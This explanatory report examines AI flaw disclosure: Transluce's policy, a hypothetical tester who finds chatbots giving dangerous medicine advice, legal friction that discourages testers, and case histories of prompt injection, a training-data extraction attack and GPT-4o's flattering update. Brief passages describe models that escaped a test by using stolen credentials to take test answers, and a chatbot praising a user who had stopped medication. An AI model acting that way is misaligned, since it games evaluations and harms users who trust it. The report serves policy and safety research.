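Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has different rules for when to tell the public about a flaw once the affected companies know. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be widely seen as undesirable, malicious users must be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific technical fix must exist and be feasible. This covers ordinary cybersecurity vulnerabilities and a few severe failures of an AI system's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak. Most other flaws are behavioral, including flattery of users, manipulation, hate speech, and harm to users' mental health.

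Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first and wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making an honest effort to fix it. If the vulnerability may also affect other developers' systems, Transluce may send them details too. For a behavioral flaw, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether keeping the flaw secret protects the public. Publishing the flaw may help people choose a safer product without helping anyone malicious.

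Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The 60-day limit and the separate treatment of behavioral flaws seem to be Transluce's own choices, so two evaluators who met the standard might publish the same flaw weeks apart.

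The medicine advice is a behavioral flaw under this policy. A repair is uncertain and might take longer than two months, and patients could protect themselves immediately if they knew about the flaw. Most of the listed considerations favor publishing early.

The tester's position is more complicated because several sets of rules might apply to her.

| Rule | Wait before publication | Does it cover the medicine advice? |
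|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, with exceptions | Probably not, as no security policy is involved |
| EU code of practice | Up to 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases | Only if a signatory had accepted her as an evaluator, and even then doubtful |
| OpenAI's bounty policy | Until OpenAI authorizes it, with a 90-day target | Unclear |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Until Anthropic gives written notice | Probably not, as problems with answers are out of scope |
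| Transluce's policy | Usually up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities, case by case for behavioral flaws | Yes, as a behavioral flaw, if Transluce had found it |

A tester who reported a flaw to several companies and wanted to stay within every promise of legal protection would have to wait for the slowest company. Publishing her results on one chatbot would also alert people to the problem in the others. A coordinator could set a single publication date for all the companies, which is one of the more useful things the proposed center would do.

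### Early warning and pressure on the company

An embargo on reporting the medicine advice would leave patients exposed while keeping little from attackers. If 1,000 patients a day had long conversations like the tester's with the first chatbot, and her 9% rate held for them, about 90 a day would receive the dangerous advice, or some 5,400 over a 60-day wait. The number of patients and the rate among them are both guesses, but they show how a software deadline could harm patients in this case.

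Publication also puts pressure on a company. A developer that learns privately of a flaw in one language may make many other repairs first, but a news story about patients who stop taking their medicines would probably lead it to fix the flaw sooner. For the medicine advice, warning people and hurrying the company are therefore both reasons to publish soon.

Pressure can produce a bad repair, however. A developer facing hostile coverage might block all medical questions in that language, including those the chatbot answers well, or train the model to handle the published conversations without fixing the general weakness. Transluce may therefore withhold some of its test material to check whether a repair works on examples the developer has not seen. The medicine tester could likewise publish two of her invented patients' histories and keep the rest for a second round of tests.

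The tester may also be wrong. If she had misunderstood how patients in her country talk about their medicines, or if an update had removed the problem the week before, a public warning would frighten people away from a chatbot that mostly gives sensible answers. Transluce does not list the chance to correct an error among its reasons for giving notice, though it presents those reasons only as examples. A week or two of notice would let the companies check the finding and prepare a statement without leaving patients uninformed for months. The tester's plan to publish within 30 days is defensible, but she would do better to publish sooner if a developer confirmed the flaw and did nothing about it.

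Secrecy matters much more for a universal jailbreak. A public description would help criminals immediately, and one developer's announcement of a fix could draw attention to the same weakness in its competitors' models. The case for a single coordinated disclosure date is therefore strong, and some details should probably never become public. Transluce reserves the right to withhold information that would mainly help malicious people, especially about models with open weights. A developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, so waiting for a patch may protect nobody. The evaluator has to choose between warning users in general terms and saying nothing.

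Transluce also makes advance notice depend on how a developer treats testers. It may give no notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect testers even without a new law. But it could also expose users of an uncooperative company's system to a flaw that becomes public before the company can fix it, so the rule works better for behavioral flaws than for dangerous jailbreaks. Transluce also warns that it may sign confidentiality agreements in return for special access to a system, and that these can prevent it from following the policy. The medicine tester has no special access and has signed no such agreement.

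### The danger of a central store

A body that receives reports about every developer's systems would hold a list of unfixed flaws, which Longpre and colleagues warn could attract attackers. The danger is realistic. According to SiliconANGLE, the models that escaped OpenAI's test in July 2026 used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A criminal would have more use for working jailbreaks than for test answers. SAFE's reports could also be sensitive, because members would preserve prompts, records of what their agents did, and credentials from each incident.

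FLARE-AI keeps a report on the reporter's own computer unless she chooses to send it, so there is no central store. Once she sends it, every recipient holds a copy, and a report sent to twelve organizations is only as safe as the least careful of them. Without a central record, FLARE-AI also loses the main benefits of a coordinator, because nobody can easily notice that three people have reported the same flaw in three different chatbots, or that one company has ignored all the reports.

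A coordinator could reduce the risk by storing sensitive reports separately, limiting who can open them, and deleting working attack prompts once the affected companies have them. Most reports of behavioral flaws would not need these precautions. Someone who stole the medicine report would learn that three chatbots sometimes give bad advice, which the tester plans to announce anyway. The sensitive parts of her file are her name and the session identifiers.

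## Whether friction suppresses reports of unfamiliar flaws

By the time the medicine tester's report reaches three developers, she has risked her accounts, broken at least one company's terms, held 400 long conversations and filled in a form whose categories barely fit what she found. Many people would have given up earlier. Supporters of safe harbors and shared reporting argue that this friction, meaning the effort, risk and uncertainty between a test and a fix, keeps flaws hidden. A stronger version of the argument is about unfamiliar flaws, which no existing category, policy or reporting form covers. Someone with an unusual idea for a test has no precedent for how the company will react and no obvious place to send the result, so friction might discourage that person most.

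When people avoid lawful and useful work because they fear the consequences, lawyers speak of a chilling effect.

### Three ways to lose a report

A developer may never learn of a flaw because nobody tested for it, because the tester kept the finding private, or because the developer rejected the report. The remedies differ, and each cause needs its own evidence. A legal safe harbor might persuade more people to test and report, but it does not help when the developer doesn't accept reports of that kind of flaw.

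| What goes wrong | How it would happen in the medicine case | Evidence that friction caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests for the flaw | She reads the ban on unsolicited safety testing and chooses another project | Accounts from people who dropped a test, or more testing where the rules are looser |
| The tester does not report it | She fears for her accounts, or does not know whom to write to | Finished findings that testers withheld, with their reasons |
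| The company turns the report away | Staff reply that wrong answers are out of scope | Rejected reports, with an outside judgment of which were sound |

Flaws that nobody has tested for are the hardest to study, because nobody knows they exist and people who drop a project rarely write about it. Companies hold records of the reports they reject, but outsiders seldom see them.

Unfamiliar flaws would go unreported more often than familiar ones even without friction, because someone has to think of a test before any rule can stop them from running it. For example, a tester would first have to think of holding long conversations about medicines in a particular language. So supporters of the stronger claim need to show that developers would hear about more unfamiliar flaws if testing and reporting were easier, not just that developers hear about fewer unfamiliar flaws than familiar ones.

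### Legal fear among security researchers

The best measurements of legal fear come from software security. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people from public vulnerability mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 gave usable answers. The invitation mentioned only "challenges" in the recipients' work, to avoid leading them. The survey then listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a particular product. The other four, such as a lack of computing equipment, were included for comparison.

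Over 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to strongly agree about legal concerns as about the other reasons, on average. About half had feared legal action, and 53% of those people had dropped or changed a project because of it. Fewer (22%) had received legal threats, and only two people had been defendants in court.

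The comments describe both untested products and unreported findings. More than 15 people had stopped researching certain targets. One person destroyed their notes, and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Others still released their findings, but anonymously. Among people who had received threats, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target, while 29% strongly disagreed.

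The results cover only 8% of the people invited, and those who had been through a dispute may have been more willing to answer. But the mailing lists would have missed anyone too afraid to enter the field. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

Researchers can reduce their legal risk by asking permission first, which Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 companies for permission to examine a product. The team excluded cases in which it could not confirm that the company had received the request or the exchange departed from its procedure. Among the remaining companies, 13 of 33 agreed to requests from academics and 2 of 20 agreed to requests from independent researchers. Only five refused outright, while many others never replied or let the conversation lapse. Four of the 15 that agreed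 wanted editorial control over the publication.

The gap between academics and independents is statistically significant, but status may not fully explain it. Of the independents' 20 companies, 17 had no public disclosure policy, compared with 18 of the academics' 33, and companies with a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree. Still, a pharmacist who wrote to an AI company for permission could reasonably expect no reply. Two researchers whom the team tried to recruit withdrew from the study because they feared retaliation from companies, which is a small piece of evidence that this fear deters testers.

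More recent figures suggest that many people carry on after a legal threat. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover the field. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those did not retract or change their work. Among those who did, some had an employer who wanted to avoid a lawsuit, and others had no lawyer to tell them how serious the threat was. Across the whole sample, 44% said fear of threats had affected what they did, but the question included threats from criminals, which 31% of the researchers had received. Respondents volunteered after seeing announcements on security websites and social media, so the percentages may not apply to the whole profession. The 63% figure also covers only work that existed when the threat arrived, not projects that people never began.

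NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure* describes an earlier survey, presented in 2016, in which most researchers who notified companies still feared legal repercussions. Although 60% cited legal threats as a reason they might not work with a vendor, 92% generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the survey report's conclusion that this fear "is not a barrier per se" but may lead researchers to disclose differently than they normally would.

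These results apply only partly to AI. The two older surveys came before the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers and before the Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute, so researchers may be less afraid of prosecution today. But AI testers depend on accounts. A person who buys a router can keep examining it even if the manufacturer objects, whereas a chatbot's developer can end a study by closing one account. Security researchers also have established habits of disclosure. Some AI testers probably skip projects or keep findings to themselves, as security researchers do, but the surveys do not show how common this is among AI testers. None included a question about whether people avoided unusual flaws in particular.

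### What AI testers have said

The evidence from AI testers is more direct, but there is much less of it. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues summarized informal discussions among themselves and fellow AI evaluators. Some researchers chose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, which might provoke a stronger reaction, or harmless prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones. Many started only after someone else had published similar work, and then stayed within the limits of that work. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or disclosed them late.

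The best available support for the stronger claim is the habit of waiting for someone else to go first. A researcher who wants to try another jailbreak on ChatGPT can use dozens of published studies to guess how OpenAI will respond, but the medicine tester may find no comparable study. If many testers wait for a precedent, friction shifts their work away from new flaws and toward ones that others have already described.

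But Longpre and colleagues don't count how many people behaved this way. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it includes only people who chose to do safety research, not those who chose not to, lacked access or were deterred by legal uncertainty. It therefore leaves out the people friction affected most, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. The paper also proposes a remedy for friction, and people who want one may be more likely to remember obstacles.

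Shayne Longpre gave an example at a U.S. Copyright Office hearing on a proposed exemption for AI research (*Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024, transcript). He said researchers in his MIT laboratory had thought about evaluating OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and emailed the company, which never answered, and they still worried about legal liability. He did not say clearly that they gave up the projects, although a lawyer for the creative industries understood him to mean that.

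Morgan Reed, head of the app developers' association that opposed the exemption, replied that better communication could solve such problems. He said that people at the hearing had contacts at the large companies and that the laboratory could have emailed him. Longpre answered that thousands of researchers could not work this way, because companies had perhaps one or two people reading such messages. Reed's reply illustrates a complaint in the 2024 paper that access to companies depends partly on whom a researcher knows.

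Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described a case in which testers might not report a flaw they find. A customer hires them to look for bias in its own software, and they discover that the problem comes from the underlying large language model, which another company owns. Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report such flaws, since the customer's permission did not protect work on the other company's model. She did not say how often this happened or whether anyone had withheld a report.

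In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers without connections to the leading laboratories feared losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at those companies. A safe harbor would not remove the fear about jobs, because a company can decline to hire someone without giving a reason.

Longpre and colleagues found that ignorance of the reporting channels is common, and it may stop as many reports as fear does. The right channel is probably harder to identify for an unfamiliar flaw, because its finder cannot look up the category. The FLARE-AI paper suggests that filling in several forms "likely dampens reporting," and Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find. Both statements are plausible, but neither comes with a figure.

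### Flaws outside a program's scope

Companies write the scope of a bounty or reporting channel in advance, so it can list only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of. They exclude even some of those. According to the FLARE-AI paper, Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts three in its bounty program, and it sends violations of its content rules to other channels.

The same paper sorts 12 reporting systems by what they accept. Anthropic's form on HackerOne, Google's AI bounty, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd and CERT/CC took only vulnerabilities. OpenAI's other form took safety incidents. Five of the 12 accepted hazards, which is probably how the medicine tester's finding would be labeled, but none of the four forms run by AI developers did.

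OpenAI and Anthropic do accept reports about harmful answers outside their bounty programs, but the tester normally gets no payment and, at Anthropic, no promise of legal protection. This probably matters little to a professor with a salary and a university lawyer, and much more to someone who tests chatbots for a living or works alone.

At the 2024 hearing, Reed gave a reason for narrow scopes. A company can check whether a security tester got into a machine, but whether an answer is biased depends on the reader's culture and expectations. "Bias is not bullion," he said, and he worried that paying for it would turn the search into a game. This is a fair objection to paying for every odd answer, but it is weaker against a report with a measured rate, such as dangerous advice in 18 of 200 conversations, because the company can repeat the conversations and count for itself.

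A narrow scope can therefore be reasonable and still exclude sound reports. Outsiders can't tell how many without seeing the rejected reports.

### Findings that came out anyway

The published record is the strongest evidence against a general chilling effect. Many of the findings that Longpre and colleagues listed in 2024 came from research that companies' terms discouraged or prohibited, yet researchers published them under their own names. Longpre also told the Copyright Office about recent research showing that models were much more vulnerable in other languages than in English, which is similar to what the medicine tester found. Companies did not consistently punish the work, and OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

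Testers worried about a ban could do most of a study on a downloaded open-weight model and send the commercial product only a few prompts at the end, as researchers did in 2023 with an attack that used odd-looking text. This works for flaws that many models share, but not for studying how one product behaves after several dozen exchanges.

Competition also leads researchers to publish their findings. Longpre said in his talk that academics want to post their results on Twitter before someone else does, and the FLARE-AI paper notes that many jailbreaks are posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. In these cases, a confusing reporting process leads researchers to disclose the flaw publicly rather than keep it to themselves, and the developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else.

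However, people mostly post flaws they can show in a screenshot. One picture is enough to show a jailbreak, while a flaw that appears in 9% of long conversations takes weeks to establish and looks like an ordinary mistake in any single example. The large number of jailbreaks online is therefore good evidence that bans do not silence people who test for jailbreaks, but poor evidence about unnamed flaws that only careful counting can reveal.

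### How new flaws reached developers

The histories of particular flaws can show what helped or delayed them, but only for flaws that eventually became known.

Prompt injection had no name when the security startup Preamble found it in an OpenAI model and, by its own account, reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. The wider public learned of the problem that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Simon Willison named it. Preamble then published its earlier report. That report had gone to one company, while the posts could reach anyone building a product on a language model. The name also made it possible to list the flaw. OWASP later ranked it first among the weaknesses of applications built on language models, and by 2025 most AI vendors with a disclosure policy accepted reports of it. Developers have not found a complete fix, so the name has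 helped people discuss the flaw more than remove it.

In July 2023 a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it release passages from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI privately at the end of August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day wait. They probably needed the weeks before the private report to prove that the text came from the training data, which they did by matching it against a huge collection of web pages. They also sent drafts to the developers of other models they had studied. Reporting the flaw was easier for them than it would be for most people, because they were well-known researchers who knew the security field's customs. Earlier work had also established that models memorize their training data, so the type of harm was already recognized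 even though the trigger was new. In December journalists noticed that ChatGPT was answering the same request with a warning that it might violate OpenAI's rules, so anyone repeating the test now risked a penalty.

The third case began with ordinary users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became excessively flattering. In one widely shared example it praised a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had thought before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company's formal evaluations and user trials had looked good. Researchers had already described the tendency in published papers, so the flaw was unfamiliar only in the sense that OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for it. OpenAI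 gave the testers' concern little weight until hundreds of millions of people had access to the model and enough of them complained.

This is the clearest example of a company turning away a finding because it had no process for handling it. No ban, legal threat or bad reporting form was involved. A safe harbor would have made no difference, because the testers already had the company's approval and told the right people. A rule allowing unexplained doubts to delay a release might have helped.

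Reid Southen, who studied Midjourney, was closer to an individual outsider. Repeated suspensions made his work more expensive but did not stop it. Someone with less money or determination might have stopped after the first ban, and so would not appear in any list of cases.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The three losses compound. Suppose that, for a familiar flaw, the probability is 0.8 that an independent tester looks for it and finds it, 0.6 that the tester then reports it, and 0.7 that the developer accepts the report and works on the flaw. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. If the figures for an unfamiliar flaw are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the probability is 0.06. These numbers are invented to show how the losses combine and which remedy would help most under given conditions.

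| Case | Tested | Reported | Accepted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flaw | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.336 |
| Unfamiliar flaw | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar, with testing raised | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| Unfamiliar, with reporting raised | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar, with acceptance raised | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

Out of 1,000 unfamiliar flaws, testers find 500 and report 200, and companies accept 60 of those reports. The largest loss is at testing, but raising acceptance to the level for familiar flaws would help more. It would bring the total to 140 accepted reports, while raising testing to the familiar level would bring it to only 96, because most of the newly found flaws would be lost at the later steps. The total grows in proportion to the improvement at each step, and acceptance would more than double, from 0.3 to 0.7, while testing would rise by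 60%.

A different guess reverses the result. If testers found only one unfamiliar flaw in ten, the starting probability would be 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. Raising the chance of finding a flaw to 0.8 would increase this to 0.096, while raising acceptance to 0.7 would increase it to 0.028. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so companies and legislators deciding between safe harbors and wider scopes have to guess them.

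The example also assumes each flaw has only one chance of being found and reported. Suppose ten people each have an independent probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of finding and reporting the same unfamiliar flaw. The probability that at least one does is about 0.89. But if the company applies the same scope rule to all ten reports, the probability of acceptance stays at 0.3, so the probability that the flaw is reported and accepted is about 0.27. Adding testers can never raise it above 0.3. A determined tester can get around this limit by publishing, as Goodside did with prompt injection.

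The steps may also affect one another, because testers who expect a rejection may not report. Wider scopes could therefore raise reporting as well as acceptance. If both rose to their levels for familiar flaws, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Some of the gap between 0.336 and 0.06 would remain even if testing carried no risk, so the gap does not measure the effect of friction. Removing every threat of a ban or lawsuit might raise testing for unfamiliar flaws only from 0.5 to 0.55, because most people would still not think of the test. The total would then rise from 0.06 to 0.066, and the stronger claim would be nearly false for testing, no matter how many unfamiliar flaws went unfound.

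### Tests that could measure the effect

A better survey would be the cheapest first step. It should include people who dropped an idea as well as those who published, and it should sample beyond safety researchers. Pharmacists, translators and teachers may notice odd behavior in a chatbot without thinking of themselves as testers. The survey could borrow the 2017 method of listing legal concerns among other possible reasons, such as lack of time or money. It should also ask about the last idea each person abandoned, so that a reviewer can judge whether that idea was unfamiliar. People's memories of why they gave something up are unreliable, so the answers could suggest causes but not measure them.

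Because companies adopt safe harbors at different times, HackerOne could count the reports each company's program received in the months before and after it adopted the AI safe harbor statement, and compare the change with that in programs that had not adopted it during the same months. This would control for influences that affect all programs, such as a flood of AI-written reports. A reviewer who did not know the adoption dates would sort the reports into familiar and unfamiliar kinds. If friction holds back reports of unfamiliar flaws more than others, the total should rise after adoption, and unfamiliar flaws should make up a larger share of the sound reports.

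This design has two weaknesses. A company that adopts a safe harbor may widen its scope or hire more staff at the same time, and the extra reports could come from those changes. Testers may also not know about the promise, and then reports would stay flat even if fear were an obstacle. Asking new reporters whether they had read the policy would help with this problem. HackerOne promotes the statement, so someone else should analyze the data.

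To measure acceptance, researchers could send the same unusual report to several channels, along with a familiar one for comparison. Both reports would have to be true, equally well documented and judged equally serious by outside reviewers. The medicine advice and an ordinary jailbreak could be the pair. The researchers would record whether and how quickly each company replied, whether it reproduced the flaw and whether it changed anything. They could randomly assign half of the reports to be sent from university addresses and half from individuals. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues varied the sender in their permission study, but their independent researchers happened to write mostly to companies without a disclosure policy. Balancing the two groups by company policy in advance would avoid that.

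The main difficulty is the small number of channels. If 12 channels each received one pair, and eight accepted the familiar report while four accepted the unfamiliar one, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers would therefore need to send each channel several pairs, spread over months. Because staff would spend time on every report, the flaws must be real, and the researchers should tell the companies about the study afterward.

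Comparing open and closed models would help isolate the effect of account bans, because nobody can suspend a person who runs a downloaded model. Researchers could collect flaws first discovered in open-weight models and, with the developers' permission, check for the same flaws in closed ones. If many were present in the closed models but had not been reported there, something would be keeping testers away or keeping their findings private. A fair comparison would count only flaws that a person could find by typing into a chat window, because open models also let researchers examine a model's internals and keep a fixed version to study.

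The medicine advice would suit this comparison well. If testers kept finding flaws like it in downloaded models but almost never in hosted chatbots that also have them, account rules would be a likely cause. If they rarely found them in either, the more likely explanation would be that few people have thought to look, and protecting testers' accounts would not help much.
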